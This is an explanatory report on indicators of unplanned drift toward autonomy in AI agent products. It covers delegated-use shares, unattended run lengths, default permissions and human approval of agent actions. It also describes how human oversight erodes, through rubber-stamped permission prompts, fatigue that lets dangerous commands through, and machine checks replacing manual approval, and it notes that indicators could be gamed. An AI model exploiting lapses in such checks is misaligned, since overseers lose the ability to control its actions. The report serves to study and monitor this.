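# Indicators of unplanned drift toward autonomy in AI products

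## What drift toward autonomy means in an AI product

Drift toward autonomy is a lasting increase in how much an AI product does without a person directing or checking it, when nobody decided on that increase as such. The products discussed here run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have gone from answering questions to editing files, sending email and working for hours at a stretch. Part of that change happened without any single decision, as settings loosened and users stopped checking. Spotting drift requires some terms, most of which describe what happens between a user's request and the product's reply.

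### From answering to acting

If someone asks a chat assistant why a program crashes, it replies with an explanation and perhaps some corrected code, which the person pastes in and runs to see whether it works. An agent given the same request opens the file, changes it, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code, where it writes that chat-based assistants "only respond with text you must apply yourself". Use of the chat assistant is *advisory*, because the system informs and the person does the work, while use of the agent is *delegated*, because the person hands the task over.

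There is no generally accepted definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. For following a product over time, a simpler definition is enough. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, where a tool is any action the model can request, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web.

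A language model alone answers one prompt and stops, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* points out. It can request a tool, but other software, called the *harness*, has to carry out the request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's message into a prompt, along with instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a message for the user. Everything from the user's message to that reply is one *turn*. Whether the reply reports success or asks a question, the product then stops and waits.

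The harness also enforces permissions. Before it runs an action, it can show a *permission prompt*, which asks the person to approve that one action. The *default permission* is whatever the product lets the agent do when the user has changed no settings. When Anthropic first released the feature described in its *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default required a person to approve every file edit and shell command. *Auto-approval* is any setting under which actions run without a person approving each one. Some products then replace the person with a *machine check*, an automated classifier that allows or blocks each action.

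An *unattended run* is a stretch of agent work in which no person gives input or approval. A long turn is not always unattended, because a person may be answering permission prompts throughout it. If someone approves thirty commands during a forty-minute turn, the unattended runs are the short gaps between approvals.

Much of this is recorded in *telemetry*, the usage data that a product collects. In Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents, the telemetry shows whether an action was approved by the user, rejected by the user, or started automatically under existing permissions. A shared identifier links every event that followed from one request, so an administrator can reconstruct the full sequence.

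### Five levels, by what the user does

The most useful scale for this subject is based on the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels and illustrates each with the same request, from a user who wants to know how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The model, tools and computer stay the same at every level, and only the division of labor between the user and the agent changes.

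| Level and user's role | What happens with the request | Products placed there in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarizes a report on request and offers code completions. | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user hands over the reading, keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's work at any point. | OpenAI Operator |
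| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks which literature deserves a closer look. The user can comment, pause it and request changes, but cannot take over. | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4. Approver | The agent shows its plan without inviting comment and picks the datasets itself. It turns to the user for a password, or to confirm the format of the report. | Devin, Manus |
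| 5. Observer | The agent delivers the finished report. The user can read an activity log and press an emergency off switch. | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Because the same agent can operate at any of the five levels, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use. An agent that runs all day in the background with only a calculator has high autonomy but low agency, and can do little harm.

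Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose an alternative scale based on what the system controls. It ranges from models whose output has no effect on how the program runs to models that write and execute new code. They argue against building systems at the top of the scale because risks to people grow as users cede control. The scale is too coarse for tracking a product across releases. A coding agent writes and executes code whether its user approves every command or none, so it would stay near the top even if the user's involvement fell to nothing.

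The user-role scale also has a gap, because Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without user involvement, and people do not always use a product as intended. An approver who clicks "yes" without reading is close to being an observer, though the product still sits at level 4. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the open questions for that level, and it is one of the main ways drift happens.

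### Capability, permission and use

*Capability* is what the model can do, usually measured in tests. *Permission* is what the product's settings let it do. *Exercised autonomy* is how far the product acts without human direction or checking in actual use. These can differ, since a capable model may have narrow permissions, and cautious users may closely supervise a product with wide permissions.

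A model can exercise much less autonomy in a product than it is capable of handling. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares the length of Claude Code's turns with an estimate from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code at the time, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the comparison is loose, because METR's figure is the time a person would need and Claude Code's is elapsed time. Anthropic still concluded that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised, partly because the longest turns had lengthened smoothly across model releases instead of jumping with each one.

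Anthropic describes exercised autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". A change in any one of the three can increase it, even if the other two stay the same.

One source of drift can be the model. Anthropic's guidance for Claude Fable 5 describes it as sustaining longer autonomous work than Claude Opus 4.8, with runs that last several days. A user who switches from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 without changing any settings or habits may come back to find that it has done far more while they were away.

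Changes to the product can also make an unchanged model more autonomous. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check, and the harness nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Some product changes lie outside the permission settings, so an audit of permissions alone would miss them. For example, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes replacing fixed rules in Claude Code's built-in instructions, such as those on when to write code comments, with room for the model's own judgment.

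Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had evidently switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, so the rise in auto-approval overstates the drop in checking.

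### What counts as drift

Drift is a lasting rise in exercised autonomy that nobody decided on as such. Temporary changes don't count as drift. For example, Claude Code's longest turns got shorter after mid-January 2026, and one of Anthropic's guesses was that users had gone back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

The words "as such" matter more. Every rise in autonomy involves decisions, such as a developer's decision to train the model or a user's decision to switch on auto-approval. But each user decides only about their own work. If half a million people make the same choice over a year, the product's character changes without anyone choosing that. For a rise to count as decided, someone responsible for the product must have considered the rise itself and accepted it. Three cases test the definition.

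The first is an announced change of default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) told users that new sessions on most paid plans would start with the machine check in place of manual approval. The company gave a date and reasons, so the change was a decision, not drift. Exercised autonomy still rises because people check less, even though the classifier caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did in Anthropic's tests. The definition applies whether a rise is good or bad. If users respond to the new default by handing over much larger tasks than anyone planned for, that further rise is drift, because nobody decided on it.

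The second case is users who gradually stop reading permission prompts. The settings and the model don't change, and users still respond to every prompt, but they no longer check what they approve. If the habit lasts, this is a clear case of drift, and a log of approvals would look normal. Some evidence suggests that attention fades. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this is weak evidence alone because most prompts probably concern harmless commands. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The experiment measured fatigue within a single session, in a test environment where the testers had no code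 of their own to lose. It did not measure whether attention stays low from month to month, as drift requires.

A new model that asks fewer questions under unchanged settings is the hardest of the three cases to classify. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), Opus 4.7 handles ambiguity better than Opus 4.6 and can work through ambiguous tasks with less direction. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra model as filling in routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome. If the developer set out to reduce questions and weighed what might go wrong when the model guesses, the rise in autonomy was a decision. If fewer questions came as a by-product of training for better results, it was drift, even if the release notes mention it, because release notes are evidence that the company noticed the change but only weak evidence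 that it chose it.

A new model can also make a product less autonomous. OpenAI's guidance for the later GPT-6.2 Astra warns that the model may respond to an unclear request by suggesting a next step and then waiting. A rise in autonomy from one release to the next therefore can't be assumed without measuring it.

### What a good indicator needs

An *indicator* is a quantity, measured the same way across releases, whose change is evidence that exercised autonomy has changed. There are four main candidates. The share of delegated use is the fraction of use in which people hand over a task instead of asking for advice. The length of unattended runs is how long the agent works before a person next gives input or approval. Default permissions are what a new user's agent may do before anyone changes a setting. Human confirmations are the approvals people give, and how often the approval step stops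 an action that should not run.

A useful indicator of drift has to track exercised autonomy, which depends on how much direction and checking people actually give an agent. Capability benchmarks don't measure this. Neither does a test that Feng and colleagues propose, in which a standby user gives an agent more and more help until it passes a set of tasks, because the result is the least help the agent *needs*. Turn length is a closer measure, but a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn with no more supervision than before. Averages can also shift through a *mix effect*, when a product's mix of users changes but no group behaves differently.

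An indicator must also mean the same thing from version to version, and product vocabulary makes this harder. In Claude Code's settings, "default" still names the mode in which a person approves each action, although recent versions start ordinary interactive sessions in auto mode. An analyst who charted the share of sessions in "default" would see it fall and might conclude that users were abandoning the standard setting, when in fact the standard setting had changed.

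The effort a measurement takes also matters, because someone has to repeat it at every release. Looking up a default permission in the documentation takes minutes, but it shows only what the product permits. Finding out whether people read what they approve comes much closer to measuring exercised autonomy, but Anthropic needed a study with more than a thousand paid participants to do it.

Finally, an indicator should be hard to game. A developer could shorten the agent's measured turns by having it stop now and then to ask a needless question, or raise the number of human confirmations by adding prompts for harmless actions. Neither change would give people more control, and if attention fades with each extra prompt, the second would make users less likely to notice a prompt for a dangerous action.

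## Measuring how much use is delegated rather than advisory

Product logs do not record whether a person wanted advice or handed over a task. A developer has to infer it from what people typed and what the system did, usually in five steps:

1. Choose what to count: conversations, single requests, users or tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write text.
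2. Write the categories, with definitions clear enough for someone else to apply.
3. Draw a random sample of usage and have a language model put each item in a category.
4. Check some of the labels against human judgment, or against something the product records anyway.
5. Report the share in each category, separately for each product.

Several of these choices can move the result by more than usage itself moves in a year.

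### Five types of interaction

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, uses this method. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) covers one million conversations from one week in December 2024 on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. A Claude model assigned each conversation to one of five types, which the researchers sorted into two groups.

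| Type | What the person does | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over the whole task, with little back-and-forth | Wants a technical document put into a standard format | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over the task and reports what happened | Pastes in a script's error message, then the next one | Automation |
| Task iteration | Refines the result together with the system | Wants a draft marketing strategy, then more concrete metrics in it | Augmentation |
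| Learning | Seeks an explanation | Wants to know how neural networks work | Augmentation |
| Validation | Seeks a check on their own work | Wants to know if the logic of a database query is right | Augmentation |

Automation is close to delegated use, and augmentation is close to advisory use. Handa and colleagues found 43% automation and 57% augmentation.

The labeling model's instructions were to pick whichever type appeared most often in a conversation, and to answer "None" freely when it could not tell. A conversation that starts with three questions and ends with the user delegating a task therefore gets one label, probably "learning".

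To validate the labels, the researchers checked 150 conversations by hand and judged that the model had chosen the best type in 90.7% of them. For privacy reasons, the analysis system shows researchers only aggregate results, so they drew the 150 from conversations on which users had submitted feedback, which Anthropic is allowed to read. Users who submit feedback may not be typical.

A labeling error rate of about one in ten makes changes in the delegated share look smaller than they are. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of delegated conversations and 90% of advisory ones. If the true delegated share is *p*, the measured share is 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. A real rise from 40% to 60% would then look like a rise from 42% to 58%. Sampling error is much smaller, at about a tenth of a percentage point with a million conversations.

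The grouping is more open to dispute than the labels. The vast majority of feedback loops in the 2024 data concerned coding and debugging. In a chat window the person tests the code, whereas a coding agent tests its own, so a feedback loop becomes a directive request when a user moves from chat to an agent. Both types count as automation, so the automation share stays the same even though the person has stopped testing. The directive share, measured separately, would rise.

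*The AI Skills Shift* (2026) groups the types differently from Anthropic, counting feedback loops as augmentation. Using 3,364 task-level patterns from the Index's data, it reports 78.7% augmentation and 21.3% automation. Feedback loops made up 32.5% of those patterns, so Anthropic's grouping, which counts them as automation, would have given about 54% automation. A company could therefore choose the grouping that made its trend look better.

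### The series from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic has repeated the measurement several times. From August 2025 it also covered the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software.

| Sample | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 43% automation, 57% augmentation (41% and 56% in a later report); 27% directive | No data |
| August 2025 | 49% automation, 47% augmentation; 39% directive | 77% automation, 12% augmentation |
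| November 2025 | 45% automation, 52% augmentation; 32% directive | About 75% automation; 64% directive |
| February 2026 | Augmentation slightly higher than in November | Automation sharply lower than in November |

The two versions of the 2024 figures probably differ because the later version's total includes conversations that fit none of the five types.

In August 2025, automation exceeded augmentation on Claude.ai for the first time. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) suggested that models had become better at getting things right the first time, or that people had grown more confident about handing over whole tasks. They added that the user base might also have changed. The shift appeared across a wide range of occupations, so a change in the mix of tasks is an unlikely cause.

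Part of the rise came from Anthropic's switch from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 as its labeling model. When Appel and colleagues relabeled the August data with the older model, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. If the older model gives the fairer comparison, automation had risen by about four points since the first sample, not eight.

The same problem affects the next reading. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* report (2026) put automation at 45% in November 2025, down four points. By then Anthropic had switched labeling models again, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the previous switch had produced a gap of exactly four points on identical data. Anthropic considers such effects modest. The fall also appeared across many kinds of work, and the directive share dropped by seven points, so some of the decline is probably real, though its size is much less certain. Anthropic interprets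 the results to mean that automation is still rising slowly and that the August figure overstated the pace.

The share of delegated use in a single product can mislead. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly on Claude.ai in February 2026, but this does not by itself show that people had become less willing to delegate, because the mix of tasks had also changed. Coding was moving out of the chat product. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API, where Claude Code accounted for much of the traffic. New sign-ups also brought casual users with questions about sports and home maintenance. Between November and February, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of school holidays.

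Tracking only a chat product can show a decline in delegation while delegation is growing, if users move some of their work to an agent. Suppose that 40 of 100 chat conversations are about coding, and 24 of those are automated. Of the other 60, 18 are automated, so the automation share is 42%. If 20 of the coding conversations, 12 of them automated, move to an agent that carries out every task, the chat product's share falls to 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. The share across both products rises to 50 out of 100, or 50%.

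The example assumes that coding conversations were more automated than the rest. Anthropic describes the coding work that moved as augmentative. If so, losing it would have lowered augmentation on Claude.ai, and the rise must have come from the new casual questions. In either case, the chat figure does not show that work moved from a product where people iterate to one where they delegate.

The API figures have a different flaw. Each record is one prompt and one response, with nothing to link it to the exchanges before or after. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small calls, and each call gets its own label. As more Claude Code traffic entered the sample, the API's automation share fell sharply, even though a coding agent is a very clear case of delegated use. Augmentation in the API rose only slightly, so most of the lost share must have gone to records that fit none of the five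 types. This may be because a single call from the middle of a coding session gives the labeling model too little context.

Later figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Cadences* report samples usage continuously instead of for one week, and it pools chat conversations with those in the agent Cowork. Part of any rise in the combined automation share could therefore come from Cowork's growth, not from a change in how people use chat.

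### Users, tokens or turns

The choice of unit matters most when a small group of people uses an agent heavily. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared the use of ChatGPT and Codex among people with personal accounts, people with business accounts and OpenAI staff in the 28 days to June 11, 2026.

| | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
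| Active users who used Codex at all | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |

Almost nobody with a personal account delegates work to Codex, but Codex already produces about a sixth of the output tokens that it and ChatGPT generate for these accounts. Its share of tokens is much larger than its share of users because the few people who use Codex use it far more intensively than the rest use ChatGPT.

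Even with tokens as the unit, Codex's share depends on whether it is averaged across users or calculated from their combined tokens. Among engineers with business accounts, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens but 88.3% of all engineers' tokens. Among legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. A few heavy users can create this gap. If nine engineers each generate 1,000 tokens in ChatGPT and the tenth generates 50,000 in Codex, the average engineer's Codex share is 10%, while Codex's share of the total is about 85%.

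In chat, the unit of counting seems to matter less. Handa and colleagues found almost the same spread of occupations whether they counted conversations or accounts, though they did not run that check on the five interaction types.

The average delegated share across users shows whether the habit of delegating is spreading. The delegated share of total use shows how much of the product's work now happens by delegation, and a few heavy users can raise it steeply. A company that publishes only one of these figures leaves out information needed to assess drift.

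Token counts also measure the machine's output, so they can grow when delegation does not. An agent generates tokens as it reasons and requests tools, and a new model may write more than its predecessor for the same task. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025, but did not necessarily hand over 13 times as much work. Johnston and colleagues also warn that OpenAI is not a typical workplace. Its staff have no usage limits, and the company ran training sessions to get them to use Codex.

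All of these figures count Codex use as delegated and ChatGPT use as advisory. Johnston and colleagues note that the distinction is not absolute, and their figures for tool use show how rough it is. In the week before June 11, the model called at least one external tool, such as web search or code execution, in 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. About two out of five Codex turns therefore used no external tool. If people took ten ChatGPT turns for every Codex turn, ChatGPT would account for more than three quarters of all turns that used tools.

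Tool use is a poor definition of delegation. A web search to answer a factual question uses a tool, but the person only wanted information, and someone can hand over a long report that the model writes without any tools. Johnston and colleagues avoided this problem when they sorted Codex requests by task, because they told the labeling model to go by the outcome the person wanted rather than the tools that ran. Their categories include questions about how existing code works and plans for changes not yet made, which are advisory uses of an agent.

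### Who makes the decisions

A label such as "directive" covers both a one-line translation and a request to build an application. Anthropic has tried two ways to measure how much the person delegates to the system.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a Claude model listed every meaningful decision and classified each as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). The model then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude, which gave each session one number for planning and one for execution.

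On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The number of actions Claude took per prompt varied with this split. It took about eight in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

The user's share of planning decisions is more useful for tracking drift than their share of execution decisions. A user who hands coding to an agent gives up most execution decisions at once, so that share has little further to fall. If the user's share of planning decisions fell from 70% to 50% over several releases, the agent would be choosing more of the work's goals, even if the share of delegated use had not changed. The published averages cover all seven months together, so they give a starting level but not yet a trend.

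The method counts decisions without weighing them by importance, so choosing a file name could count as much as choosing a database. It also depends on the labeling model detecting each decision, which may be difficult when an agent takes the obvious route without comment.

Validation is harder here than in chat. Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the correct answer, so it used telemetry where it could. When the model labeled sessions by type of work, more than 90% of those labeled as creating or changing code had changed lines of code in the telemetry. OpenAI similarly compared its user-type labels with its own staff's job titles, and over 90% of engineers were labeled as developers. Such checks work for facts that a company already records, but no log records who made a decision, so the figures of 70% and 20% depend more on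 the model's judgment.

Anthropic's *Economic primitives* introduced the other measure, a rating of autonomy from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). It rates how far the user leaves decisions to Claude. Anthropic's example of a highly automated task with little autonomy is translating a paragraph into French. In November 2025, API requests were twice as likely as Claude.ai conversations to be directive, yet Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. In February 2026, augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly and so did the autonomy rating, so someone looking only at the automation share would have concluded that people were keeping more control.

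In the *Cadences* data, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations, mostly because people delegated more on the same kinds of task. The scale can distinguish products, but it is coarse. In November 2025, software development and everyday personal tasks both averaged about 3.5, although an agent could make very different mistakes in each. Anthropic compared the rating with a human researcher's judgment on a small set of conversations and claims only that it is "directionally accurate". A 0.1-point change between releases is therefore weak evidence of drift, especially if the labeling model also changed.

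### A recommended definition

For tracking a product across releases, the delegated share is best defined as the percentage of tasks in which the person asks the system to produce or change something and the system carries the work through to a result without the person doing any of the steps in between. A task includes all the turns in a conversation or session that serve one goal. Single turns and single API calls are too small a unit, because the difference between handing over a task and refining it together only appears over several turns.

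Under this definition, directive use counts as delegated, while learning, validation and task iteration do not. Feedback loops in which the person runs the code do not count either, but the developer should report them separately so that others can regroup the data. The label depends on the type of task, not the product, so a question to Codex is advisory and a web research job given to ChatGPT is delegated.

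The developer should report the delegated share of use for each product and for all its products together, calculated both across all tasks and as an average across users. It should also report the user's share of planning decisions alongside these figures. When the labeling model changes, the developer should run the same sample through the old and new models and publish both results, as Appel and colleagues did for August 2025.

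This definition still produces errors, some in a known direction. Handa and colleagues could not see what people did with a response after they left the chat window. Someone who asks for an essay and then rewrites half of it looks like a delegator, so the delegated share for chat products is probably too high. Anthropic's Claude Code study left out sessions in which a user or a script sends a single prompt and no conversation follows. The company calls the excluded activity substantial, and much of it runs in automated pipelines with nobody present. Leaving out these sessions makes the delegated share for agents too low, and the gap will widen if automated use grows faster than other use.

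Splitting a conversation into tasks adds another judgment that the labeling model can get wrong. It also gives every task the same weight, so ten translated paragraphs would outweigh one application built from scratch. The duration of each task has to be measured separately.

Changes in who uses the product can also move the share. Claude.ai users who signed up at least six months earlier were less likely to use it directively than newer ones, so a surge of sign-ups can raise the delegated share even if nobody changes their habits. Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with little Claude use also delegate more, even after adjusting for the kinds of task. They also found that a notable fraction of the traffic from Utah looked like coordinated abuse, with an unusually high directive share, though they concluded that it did not drive their results. Reporting new and established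 users separately and filtering out scripted traffic would remove much of this distortion.

The indicator also becomes uninformative as delegation approaches 100%. Codex accounts for 99.8% of output tokens among OpenAI staff, so its share can barely rise. If those employees stopped checking the agent's work, the figure would stay the same.

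## Measuring how long agents run without a person

Run length can keep rising after the delegated share has reached its ceiling. Measuring it requires agreement on when the clock starts and stops.

### Starting and stopping the clock

An unattended run starts when the agent begins work after a person's last input. It ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or requests approval, or when the person interrupts or sends a new message. Time spent waiting for an answer does not count, because the agent is not working.

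A 40-minute turn with quick approvals after 5, 6 and 30 minutes therefore contains unattended runs of 5, 1, 24 and 10 minutes.

Published figures mostly measure the length of turns. Anthropic starts its clock when Claude begins working and stops it when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, but does not list approvals as a stopping point. If the clock keeps running while a permission prompt waits, a two-minute job can become an hour-long turn because the user went to lunch. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which also draws on Claude Code telemetry, defines a turn as a sequence of command-line interactions "bounded by human input". If an approval counts as input, the 40-minute example becomes four turns under this definition, so two analysts could report very different lengths from the same log.

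Even a strict clock records only what people type or click, so someone who watches the screen closely for 24 minutes looks the same in the log as someone who has gone to bed.

Most runs are very short and a few are very long, so no single average describes them well. The median, which half of all runs exceed, describes ordinary use, and the 99.9th percentile, which one run in a thousand exceeds, describes the most ambitious use. A developer has to report both because one can change without the other.

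### Turn lengths in Claude Code

In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Someone who looked only at the median would have missed this increase, while looking only at the tail might have led them to think that everyone was leaving the agent alone for longer.

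Anthropic attributes the flat median to the steady arrival of new users, who give the agent less latitude than experienced users and so offset any lengthening among the people who stay. It suggests that the tail rose because heavy users were learning to trust the tool and giving it harder tasks, while the product itself improved. It could not separate these causes, though it takes the smoothness of the climb as a sign that better models were not the only one. The curve is a seven-day rolling average, which would blur a jump over a week but could not turn one into a three-month climb. A steady climb does not show whether someone at the company planned it.

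After mid-January the tail fell somewhat. Anthropic points to people returning from holiday projects and to the number of users, which doubled between January and mid-February. A doubling can lower the tail even if nobody behaves differently. Suppose a product has a million turns a week and a thousand of them last more than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If new users add another million turns, all short, the 99.9th percentile becomes the 2,000th longest turn instead of the 1,000th. It drops even though there are as many turns over 45 minutes as before.

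Latent Space, an AI newsletter, read the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. If so, at least one movement coincided with a model release. Anthropic's text mentions only the decline, and the series ends in February 2026. Its later study of Claude Code, which runs to April, reports average use of 20 hours a week per user, but that total does not show how long any one run lasted without a person. Machine checks now replace manual approval by default, and newer models are built for runs of several days, so the 45-minute figure is best treated as an early baseline.

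### How clock time misleads

A faster model can make a run much shorter. Opus 4.6, for example, has a Fast Mode that generates output 2.5 times faster than the regular version. If everything in a 45-minute run sped up by that factor, the run would last 18 minutes. In practice only the model's part speeds up, so if 15 of the 45 minutes went to running tests, the other 30 would shrink to 12 and the run would last 27 minutes. Either way, a chart of run length would show a fall even though the agent did the same work.

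Run time also understates the work done when agents work in parallel. Three agents working side by side for 20 minutes do an hour of work, but the person waits only 20 minutes. Slow servers and commands that hang cause the opposite error, because they lengthen a run without adding any work.

Clock time is still worth keeping as a measure because it shows how much opportunity a person had to notice a mistake. If an agent makes the same changes in a 45-minute run and an 18-minute run, someone who glances at the screen every 15 minutes gets two looks during the longer run and one during the shorter.

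### Alternatives to the clock

The table shows how one job would score on five measures. A single agent needs 60 minutes and 120 actions to finish the job, and a person would need about five hours.

| Measure | One agent | One agent, 2.5 times faster | Three agents in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 60 minutes | 24 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Actions between human inputs | 120 | 120 | 120 in total |
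| Total agent runtime | 60 minutes | 24 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Agents running at once | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Time the task would take a person | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |

The number of **actions between human inputs** doesn't depend on how fast the agent works, and any harness can count them. But actions differ in size. Reading a file and deploying a program to thousands of customers each count as one action. A new model that makes ten edits with one command, where the old model used ten commands, would appear less autonomous.

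**Total agent runtime** adds up the working time of all of a user's agents. For Codex, Johnston and colleagues summed the time each request to the model took to complete. They included gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses and dropped longer ones, which usually meant that the agent was paused or waiting for the user. A 25-minute wait for a person would still count as working time. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex that day had it running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock and up nearly 88% from April 7. Daily runtime was much lower outside OpenAI, though at the 99th percentile it grew by roughly 25% for business accounts and 50% for personal ones.

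A large total runtime does not imply a long run, since 71 hours could come from three agents that never stop or from 200 tasks of about 20 minutes each. OpenAI's later figures are easy to misread in the same way. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions, at a rate of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, that equals 24.8 hours of agent time per eight human hours, summed over every agent a researcher launched and all of those agents' subagents. The June figures cover all employees, leave out batch scripts and describe individual users, so the two sets of figures cannot be combined into one trend.

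**Concurrency**, the number of agents one person runs at once, shows how thinly that person's attention is spread. Johnston and colleagues counted two turns as concurrent if they ran in different threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds, and recorded each user's peak for the week before June 11. About 64% of personal users and 67% of business users never ran two at once, and most of the rest peaked at two. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% never ran two at once, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point in the week. Because these are peaks, a single overlap of just over 30 seconds moves a user from one to two.

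**The time a task would take a person** comes closest to measuring how much people hand over, but it has to be estimated. Johnston and colleagues had a language model estimate, from the text of each request, how long an experienced person would need without AI. They used a random 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of users who made at least one request estimated at more than an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. The share who made at least one estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%, about a twelvefold increase. The paper reports a nearly tenfold increase, measured from the start of 2026.

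OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the same research, calls these estimates "directional rather than exact". It also says the estimating model has access to the Codex transcripts. If that model can see how much work the agent did, a wordier agent could make the same request look bigger.

A user counts as soon as one request crosses the threshold, so people who send more requests are more likely to count. If 1% of all requests are worth more than eight hours, a user who sends 10 a month has about a 10% chance of making at least one, and a user who sends 30 has a 26% chance. Some of the rise could therefore come from heavier use, with no change in the typical request. Heavier use alone would not raise the share of all requests above eight hours.

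### Why time horizons measure something else

The best-known figures for how long AI can work are time horizons from the evaluation group METR. They are based on how long tasks take people, though readers often mistake them for how long agents run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It has an agent try each task six times, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a five-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours.

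The calculation does not include the agent's own running time, and METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repetition does not lengthen a horizon either, because METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent could work through them unattended for days, which would be a large rise in exercised autonomy with no change in the model's horizon.

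In February 2026, Anthropic compared nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with about 42 minutes for the longest turns, but the first number soon went out of date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test was running out of hard tasks. The version METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took a person eight hours or more. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

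*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, published in November. The results add far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

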